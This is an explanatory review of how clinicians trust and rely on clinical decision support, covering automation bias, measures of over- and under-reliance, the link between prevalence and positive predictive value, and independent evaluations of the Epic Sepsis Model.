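# Trust in clinical decision support: how accuracy, hospital governance and automation bias shape what clinicians do

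## What clinical decision support is, and what trusting it means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a drug warning, a risk estimate, a mark on a scan or a list of possible diagnoses. The oldest tools apply rules that experts wrote. Later ones use machine learning, which finds patterns in the records or images of past patients, and the most recent are language models, which answer in ordinary prose. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist still makes the decision with nearly all of these tools, so what happens to the patient depends on both the quality of the advice and what the clinician does with it.

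A hospital can measure the quality of a tool's advice without any clinician using it, by running the tool on past cases with known outcomes. Whether staff rely on the tool too much or too little is a separate question, which is more pressing now that 72% of US physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use at least one AI tool in their practice.

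### Four kinds of tool

Prescribing alerts are among the most common forms of decision support. Suppose a doctor on a medical ward orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. A warning appears on the screen before the order goes through. The doctor can follow it by cancelling the order or choosing another drug, or she can override it, in which case many systems ask her for a reason. A prescriber who sees no warning may assume that the software has checked the order and found nothing wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which tested 120 medical students on a simulated prescribing system, therefore counted both the false alerts that students accepted and the prescribing errors they failed to detect.

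A sepsis score uses the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It runs in the background and alerts the nurse or doctor when the estimate crosses a threshold. The clinician typically sees a number or a warning beside the patient's name. One such score, the Epic Sepsis Model from the medical-records company Epic, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Following an alert means going to the bedside, looking for a source of infection, and perhaps drawing blood cultures and starting antibiotics. Reliance on a score is hard to define because a nurse who answers the alert, examines the patient and concludes that nothing is wrong has both heeded the software and overruled it.

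Image detectors search a scan for one kind of finding. In stroke care that may be a clot blocking a large artery of the brain, which a specialist can sometimes pull out through a catheter (a thrombectomy) if the patient arrives in time. The detector analyses a CT angiogram, a scan of the arteries, and alerts the stroke team if it finds a likely clot. Acting on the alert means opening the scan at once, confirming the clot and calling in the thrombectomy team. Sánchez describes a trial in four stroke centres in which such a detector, combined with secure group messaging, made thrombectomy start about 11 minutes earlier among 243 treated patients. The investigators had sized the trial to detect a difference in treatment time, so it could not establish whether patients recovered better.

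Clinicians usually start the exchange with a language model. A clinician might type in the history and test results of a man with six weeks of fever and a new heart murmur, and get back several paragraphs listing possible diagnoses, the reasons for each and suggested tests. Following the advice might mean ordering an ultrasound of the heart, or dropping the diagnosis she had in mind. One such service, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 monthly users among US clinicians in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Questions about diagnosis made up 13.9% of the queries, and questions about treatment were more common.

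Some of these tools give advice that is much easier to check than others. A neurologist can look at the artery in question and see whether a clot is there. Sánchez points out that checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This difference may explain why detectors have improved clinicians' performance in randomised trials, while access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in the one trial the review found, though that trial did not test this explanation.

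### Trust, reliance and error

*Trust* in the clot detector is a clinician's belief that its advice is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the clinician does with the advice, such as calling the team because of a flag, changing a reading, or setting the flag aside. Trust and reliance can differ. A radiologist may say in a survey that she distrusts the detector and still, at four in the morning, skip the second look at a scan it didn't flag.

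*Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A neurologist who dismisses the detector's flag of a real clot as another false alarm is showing *under-reliance*. Checking the scan before acting is not under-reliance unless the neurologist then rejects a correct flag.

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and it takes two forms. Suppose the detector marks a clot where the scan shows only a blur from the patient's movement, and the neurologist sends the patient for a thrombectomy. She has made a *commission error* by acting on wrong advice. Now suppose there is a clot, but the detector raises no flag and the radiologist reports a clear scan. He has made an *omission error* if he missed the clot because the tool did not flag it. Omission errors may be more insidious because there is no flag to question. *Artificial intelligence,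 bias and clinical safety*, a paper written for clinicians, describes the influence of automated advice as reportedly strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It produces over-reliance, but over-reliance can also have other causes. For example, a radiologist might study the whole scan carefully, misread the same blur that the detector misread, and report a clot. This radiologist has followed wrong advice, but not because of automation bias. A colleague who accepted the advice without checking the scan would file the same report. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs either a comparison group that works without the tool or a record of what each clinician thought before seeing the advice.

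PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a medication mix-up in which a commission error persisted despite a warning sign. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the correct entry in the ordering system instead of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but she believed the screen.

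### Three measures of accuracy

Judging reliance on a tool requires knowing how often the tool is right, which can be measured in several ways. In a hypothetical example, a stroke centre runs the clot detector on 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain a clot. The software flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clear scans. An emergency department runs the same software on 1,000 patients with vaguer symptoms, only 20 of whom have a clot. There, the software flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980.

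| Measure | In words | Stroke centre | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the scans with a clot, the share that the tool flags | 90/100 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Specificity | Of the scans without a clot, the share that the tool leaves unflagged | 855/900 = 95% | 931/980 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the tool's flags, the share that are correct | 90/135 = 67% | 18/67 = 27% |

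These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, while the positive predictive value is much lower where clots are rare, because the many clear scans produce more false flags than the few clots produce true ones. Clinicians mostly experience a tool through its flags. Almost three in four flags in the emergency department would be false, so staff there could reasonably think less of the software than their colleagues in the stroke centre do.

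Real tools can perform much worse than this. Sánchez reports an independent evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays in which the Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and had a specificity of 83%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising this. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to judge what share of them are correct.

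### Origins in aviation

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on pilots and other people who supervise automatic machinery. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *misuse* of automation (over-reliance) from its *disuse* (neglect or underuse). They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is. The emergency department in the table above has this problem. They used *abuse* to describe managers and designers automating a task without due regard for the effect on the people who supervise it.

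The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the misuse of automation and gave automation bias its standard definition, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In one study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Afterwards, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. People's accounts of how they used an automated aid are therefore weak evidence of how they actually used it.

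A simpler experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows the trade-off. In a simulated flying task, 80 undergraduates each handled 100 events, watching gauges and a map while steering. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong prompt on another six. The students with the aid knew it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by checking them.

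Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, and only one student resisted all six. They still did better overall, with about 89% of responses correct compared with 84%, because the aid was right most of the time. Students followed its wrong prompts even though they trusted it less than its reliability warranted, estimating that reliability at about 82% on average when it was 94%. A questionnaire about trust would not have predicted this. The participants were students at a computer with nothing at stake, so these rates should not be applied to hospitals.

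In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, an attitude that grows out of beliefs about a machine, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Trust needs to match what the machine can do, and they call this match *calibration*. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability. One of their examples of excessive reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. When trust falls short of the machine's capability, they call it distrust, and they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

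Two finer distinctions in their paper apply directly to hospital software. *Resolution* is how closely trust tracks differences in capability. It would be poor if the clot detector became much less accurate after a change of scanner but the radiologists' trust barely changed. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions, and is unrelated to the accuracy measure of the same name. A radiologist might rightly trust the detector on the large arteries and distrust it on the small ones, a difference that a single trust score for "the AI" would hide.

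### The first evidence from medicine

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) brought this research into medicine with their systematic review, *Automation bias*, which later papers often date to 2012. They searched for studies of automation bias in any field, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74 of the 13,821 papers they found. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but decision support also introduced new errors that researchers studying it had often failed to recognise.

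People usually cite the review for its finding that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), the doctoral thesis behind the review, gives the full calculation, which uses four of the 74 studies. Each study compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who judged the same kind of case without it. Those with the wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it.

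A relative risk is the first of these risks divided by the second. The weighted, pooled relative risk from the four studies is 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44, so the data are consistent with an increase of 11% to 44%. The estimate means that wrong decisions were 26% more likely with wrong advice than without advice, not that clinicians follow wrong advice 26% of the time. The absolute difference is 12 percentage points, or one extra wrong decision for every eight or nine made with wrong advice. Clinicians often got these hard cases wrong unaided, so nearly four in five of the errors in the wrong-advice group would probably have happened anyway.

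The 26% figure also comes from studies of old software, dating from 1995 to 2009. Three of the four studies tested computer interpretations of electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in computer-generated orders for children's drug infusions, a task quite different from using advice about a diagnosis. None of them tested a neural network that reads scans or a language model that generates arguments for a diagnosis. The 26% is decent evidence that the effect exists among clinicians, but a poor estimate of its size for a tool that a hospital might buy today.

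Goddard considers it clearer to measure how often clinicians give up a correct answer after seeing the advice, which excludes those who would have been wrong anyway. In four further studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. Clinicians in these studies also switched from wrong answers to right ones. In Friedman's 1999 study, they gained the correct diagnosis after consulting the software in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In Westbrook's 2005 study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. These studies had no control group, so some of the switching may have had little to do with the software. Few of the studies in the whole review reported how accurate the tool was, so it is hard to tell whether the clinicians who followed it were being careless or making a reasonable decision.

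## Measuring trust and measuring reliance

Researchers measure trust in a clinical tool by asking clinicians how much they trust it or, much less often, by observing what they do with its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-ratings and 17 used observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six compared trust with whether the AI was right. The methods varied too much for the review to establish how far stated trust departs from behaviour, or in which direction.

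### Asking clinicians about trust

A trust questionnaire asks clinicians how much they agree with several statements and combines the answers into a score. For example, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used five statements, including "I believe in the system", each rated on a five-point scale. Researchers usually check that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Such a pattern suggests that the statements measure a single attitude, but it doesn't show whether that attitude predicts what clinicians will do.

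Interviews can show why health workers trust or distrust a tool. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 19 of which used semi-structured interviews to assess trust, and sorted the findings into eight themes. Health workers trusted a tool more when they could see how it reached its advice (system transparency), when they had training and experience with it (training and familiarity), and when it did not disrupt their work (system usability). They wanted accurate, consistent advice (clinical reliability) and evidence that the tool worked in a range of settings (credibility and validation). They worried about who would be liable for an error (ethical considerations) and about care becoming less humane (human-centric design). They also wanted to adapt the tool to their needs and make the final decision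 themselves (customisation and control).

Only two of these themes, clinical reliability and validation, are mainly about whether the advice is right. A hospital might therefore raise trust in an inaccurate tool by improving training and screen layout. The review does not estimate how much each theme matters, because the studies differed too much to combine. None of the methods it lists for assessing trust recorded whether clinicians followed advice.

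A more recent study has the same limitation. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% (95% confidence interval 35% to 60%) agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable ward patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill patient in intensive care.

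These answers describe opinions about AI in general more than trust in a particular tool. Of the 57 respondents, 35 had never used AI in clinical practice, and the interviewees were reacting to mock alerts. The 79% figure also measures a belief about what increases trust, and more trust is not always better. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran an experiment with 274 participants. Explanations that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but participants who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

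### Comparing answers before and after advice

To measure reliance, an experimenter can ask a clinician for a diagnosis, show the tool's advice, and then ask for a final diagnosis. The first answer sets aside errors that the clinician would have made anyway. If the experimenter also knows the correct diagnosis, two calculations become possible:

*Over-reliance = right first answers abandoned for wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice*

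*Under-reliance = wrong first answers kept against right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice*

Casolin and colleagues describe two measures that many papers report instead of over-reliance and under-reliance. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of correct first answers that people keep after wrong advice, or 100% minus over-reliance. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, or 100% minus under-reliance. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) likewise counts correct first judgements that people overturned after seeing wrong output.

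In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 scans. Her first answer is right in 70, and the tool's advice is right in 80. The table assumes she never changes an answer when the advice agrees with it, and that she stays wrong whenever she and the tool are both wrong.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 0 |
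| Wrong | Right | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Her over-reliance is 5/14, or 36%, and her under-reliance is 10/24, or 42%. Her accuracy still rises from 70 to 79, because she corrects 14 wrong answers and changes only 5 right ones to wrong. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss both problems. She would have scored 80 by following the tool every time, and 94 by following it whenever it was right and keeping her own answer otherwise.

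The same radiologist would score differently in a study that recorded only final answers. She was wrong in 11 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, so the study might report over-reliance of 55%, although she had made six of those errors before seeing the advice. Her under-reliance would be 10 out of 80, or 13%, instead of 42%.

Researchers use both definitions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of which tested people with no expertise in the task. They classed ten studies under the traditional view, which is based only on the final answer, and ten under the view based on comparing the final answer with the first. The other two used ratios of the kind described below for ear infections. Readers therefore need to check which cases each paper counted before comparing figures for over-reliance.

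Experiments that ask for a first answer have a drawback too, because they could underestimate how often clinicians follow a tool that shows its advice from the start. They make clinicians think about the case before seeing the advice, which many hospital tools do not require, and may make them reluctant to change their answers. Cabitza (2026), in *Under what influence*, reports that people making decisions about MRI scans anchored on their own first answers strongly enough to undermine the AI's potential benefit.

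The method also needs many cases, because the two formulas count only those where the clinician and the tool disagree. In the invented example, the over-reliance figure is calculated from 14 of the 100 scans. If the radiologist had abandoned two more right answers, the figure would have risen from 36% to 50%.

Some advice is a number, such as a probability or a dose. Researchers can then calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far the clinician moved as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

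*Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Suppose a dermatologist puts the chance that a mole is malignant at 40%, sees that the tool puts it at 80%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she kept her estimate, 1 means she adopted the tool's, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

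This measure captures partial shifts toward the advice that leave the diagnosis unchanged. It does not show whether the clinician was right to shift, so researchers need to average it separately for correct and incorrect advice. It is also erratic when the clinician's first estimate is close to the advice. A dermatologist who moves from 78% to 80% to match the tool gets a weight of 1, the same as one who moves from 10% to 80%. If the first estimate and the advice are identical, the weight is undefined.

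### Trust and behaviour in the same study

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and behaviour in the same people. The researchers recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong.

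For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

Wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower on trust than right ones, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and cases. Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680), counting 26 with no recorded decision as rejections.

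The gap between trust and reliance is clearest in the fifth case, which contained the first wrong recommendation after four right ones. In one of the two groups, average trust fell from 5.4 in the fourth case to 3.6 in the fifth, before anyone learned that the advice was wrong. Even so, 16 of the 34 people in that group accepted it. A manager who saw only the trust ratings might have concluded that staff would catch the tool's errors.

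The people who doubted the advice and those who accepted it may have been different, so the averages do not prove that individuals noticed an error and accepted it anyway. The separation between trust scores and behaviour is still notable because one of the three trust questions asked how likely participants were to act on the advice, which should have tied the score closely to behaviour. It is much less certain how far the result applies to hospitals, because this was a small pilot study, most participants were nurses judging diagnoses in invented cases, and the tool was right less than half the time.

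The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment seem to have behaved very differently. The 223 participants averaged about 15 years of experience. Each looked at 24 images of skin lesions and placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's estimate beside their own and could move the slider. The researchers had told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and had made its estimates wrong on five of the 24 images.

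These dermatologists abandoned 82 of 569 correct first answers after incorrect advice, which is over-reliance of 14%. They kept 1,245 of 1,384 incorrect first answers despite correct advice, which is under-reliance of 90%. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given 79%. The average weight of advice was about 0.1 for both correct and incorrect advice, though slightly higher when the advice was correct. Dermatologists who reported more trust moved further towards the AI's advice, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far people moved.

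The dermatologists' 14% and the 50% in Choudhury and colleagues' study cover different sets of cases, so the gap between them does not show that specialists are much harder to mislead. The 14% covers only cases in which the dermatologist's first answer was right, while the 50% covers every wrong recommendation, because Choudhury and colleagues did not collect first answers. Küper and colleagues' counts allow a fairer comparison. The dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. That figure somewhat overstates agreement with the AI, since the researchers also scored undecided answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. Even so, it gives little reason to think that the dermatologists ended up with far fewer wrong answers than the nurses and physicians did.

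The difference remains when the AI's advice was correct. The dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 30% of those cases, while Choudhury and colleagues counted 16% of correct recommendations as rejected. The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Their specialty alone does not explain this. In an earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer 46% of the time, compared with 10% in Küper and colleagues' study. The visible slider may have encouraged people to keep their first answer. Scoring could also have hidden some shifts, because a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 40 when the correct answer was "malignant" still counted as wrong. The low weight of advice suggests that these shifts were small.

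### What a single ratio can hide

Some studies reduce all this to one or two ratios. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections with 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid without acute infection. They then diagnosed the same photographs again in a new order, this time with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

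The ratios come from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). *Technological impact* is the odds of an error without the AI divided by the odds with it. In the first round, without the AI, participants gave 1,985 wrong answers and 3,454 right ones, so the odds of an error were 0.57. In the second round, with the AI, they gave 1,615 wrong answers and 3,824 right ones, for odds of 0.42. The technological impact is therefore 1.4, and a value above 1 means the AI helped overall. By these counts, final accuracy was 70%, although the paper's text reports 75%.

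The *automation bias* ratio compares two outcomes in cases where the participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Participants abandoned their right answer 174 times and kept it 148 times. The ratio is the odds of abandoning it divided by the odds of keeping it, with both odds calculated across all 5,439 decisions. The result is 1.2, almost the same as dividing 174 by 148.

Over-reliance in these cases was 174/322, or 54%, which is more serious than a ratio of 1.2 suggests. The ratio only reaches 1 when clinicians abandon about half of their right answers, so a value below 1 does not show that over-reliance is low. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience had a ratio of 0.9, and the paper says that wrong suggestions did not mislead them, but their accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%.

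Participants kept 746 wrong answers despite correct advice and changed 784 to the right answer, which is under-reliance of 49%, but a reader couldn't tell this from the technological impact of 1.4. Technological impact also depends on how often the advice is right. The same people with the same habits would have had a lower technological impact if the researchers had made six of the suggestions wrong instead of three.

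Even counts of changed answers can overstate reliance, because people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the ear study, when the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, the participant still changed it to a wrong one 9% of the time (284 cases). In Küper and colleagues' study, where the first answer stayed on the screen, this happened in 6 of 2,853 cases. Some of the 54% over-reliance in the ear study is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings. Subtracting 9% would not correct for this, because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder, and people may waver more on hard images. Unaided participants got 41% of those three right, compared with 67% of the others. A control group that read the photographs twice without advice would have shown how often people change their answers to each one anyway.

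### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the hospital wants to know.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Will staff accept the tool, and what worries them about it? | Interviews and a trust questionnaire | Questions about this tool, not about AI in general |
| Does wrong advice make staff give up right answers? | Over-reliance | First answers, known diagnoses and plenty of cases with wrong advice |
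| Do staff miss the benefit of right advice? | Under-reliance | First answers, known diagnoses and plenty of cases that staff get wrong unaided |
| How far does the tool shift an estimate or a dose? | Weight of advice | Numerical answers, with separate averages for right and wrong advice |
| Do staff make fewer errors with the tool? | Accuracy with and without it | A comparison group, and advice that is wrong about as often as in practice |

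Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings, observed behaviour and a check of reliance against the correct answer. A hospital that can afford only one study should base its choice of method on the decision it faces. Interviews are a sensible start when staff are refusing to open a new tool, but a poor way to find out whether daily users would notice its mistakes.

Some uses of a tool don't fit any of these measures well. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care clinicians often adopted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or delayed acting. An accept-or-reject button can't record these responses. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and task performance also leave out other ways a tool can be valuable to clinicians. For example, if a tool halved the time a doctor took to reach the same diagnosis, none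 of the reliance measures in the table would change.

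## How accuracy and false alarms change trust

The hypothetical clot detector gave mostly correct flags in a stroke centre and mostly false ones in an emergency department, where clots were rarer. Before switching on a real tool, a hospital can estimate what proportion of its flags will be correct from the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the *prevalence* of the condition (the share of patients who have it).

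### From accuracy to alerts

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have the condition. The tool flags 132 of those 150 patients and wrongly flags 119 of the other 850. Staff receive 251 alerts, and 132 of them are right, so the positive predictive value is 53%.

Now suppose that only 2% of the patients have the condition. The tool flags about 18 of the 20 who have it and wrongly flags about 137 of the other 980. Staff receive about 155 alerts, and only 11% are right. The general formula is:

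*Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

An alert from this tool multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by 0.88 ÷ 0.14, or about 6.3, wherever the hospital uses it. At 15% prevalence, an alert raises the odds from 0.18 to 1.1, slightly better than even. At 2% prevalence, it raises them from 0.02 to only 0.13.

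Overall accuracy does not show this. The tool classifies 86% of patients correctly in both hospitals, and a tool that never alerted would classify 98% correctly at 2% prevalence. For half of the alerts to be right at that prevalence, specificity would have to rise from 86% to about 98%.

Although low prevalence makes alerts less reliable, it makes the absence of an alert more reliable. Among patients without an alert, about 2.4% have the condition in the first hospital and 0.3% in the second. Staff in the second hospital would have good reason to doubt the tool's alerts and to feel reassured when it gives no alert.

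One hospital seems to have stopped using a stroke tool because so few of its patients had the condition that most of the tool's flags were false. Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, describe 27 days in which an emergency department used a detector of blocked brain arteries on 48 patients, two of whom had a blockage. The detector found both and had a specificity of 92%, but two-thirds of its flags were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95% to 98% of flags were right, but in patient groups where 45% to 62% had a blockage. Radiologists came to see the detector as inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

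The difference in prevalence explains most of the gap. With the hospital's sensitivity and specificity but the manufacturer's prevalence, the positive predictive value would be 91% to 95%. Scaringi and colleagues think the radiologists' poor opinion of the tool probably came from a cognitive bias they call the *accuracy paradox*, in which a tool performs as advertised but people judge it inaccurate because most of its flags are false. But the radiologists were right that most of the flags were false, and a tool can perform as advertised without being worth the interruptions. Two blockages are far too few to show whether this tool was worth them.

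### The Epic Sepsis Model

The stroke detector's sensitivity and specificity held up in the new hospital, but the Epic Sepsis Model's often did not. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It does not measure what share of alerts will be right. *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) reported Epic's figures for that share, which were 16% at a low alert threshold and 50% at a high one.

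In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value that Sánchez reports come from this evaluation, which also found an area under the curve of 0.63. Of every 1,000 hospital stays, roughly 66 involved sepsis. The model alerted staff in about 180 stays, including 22 of those 66, and missed the other 44. An alert therefore raised a patient's chance of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to about 5%.

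Many of the correct alerts were also for patients clinicians were already treating. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

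The number of patients staff would have had to evaluate to find one case of sepsis depended on how they responded to alerts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh estimated that they would have evaluated eight patients per case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation gives that figure as 15. If staff reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have evaluated 109 patients per case.

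Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A score that rises once the doctor has ordered antibiotics may predict the diagnosis well, but it gives the doctor no new information. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

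Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the threshold can't explain the low area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. Epic also cited a smaller study at another health system that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. A poor predictor might still help patients by making staff think about sepsis more often, but an association doesn't show that it did.

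This version also performed poorly in later evaluations. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied it in two county emergency departments. Over a six-hour window, its sensitivity was 15% and fewer than 8% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

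| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version's alerts had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version's alerts were right about twice as often, but about three-quarters or more of them were still false at every site.

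Specificity, as well as prevalence, affected the share of alerts that were right at each site. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alerts were right there than at Michigan because the model's specificity was much higher. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than those that develop in hospital, often in people with complicated illnesses. A published specificity therefore depends partly on the patients studied. The same threshold can also perform differently between hospitals. A threshold score of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught a smaller share at Michigan.

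The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour until there is one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

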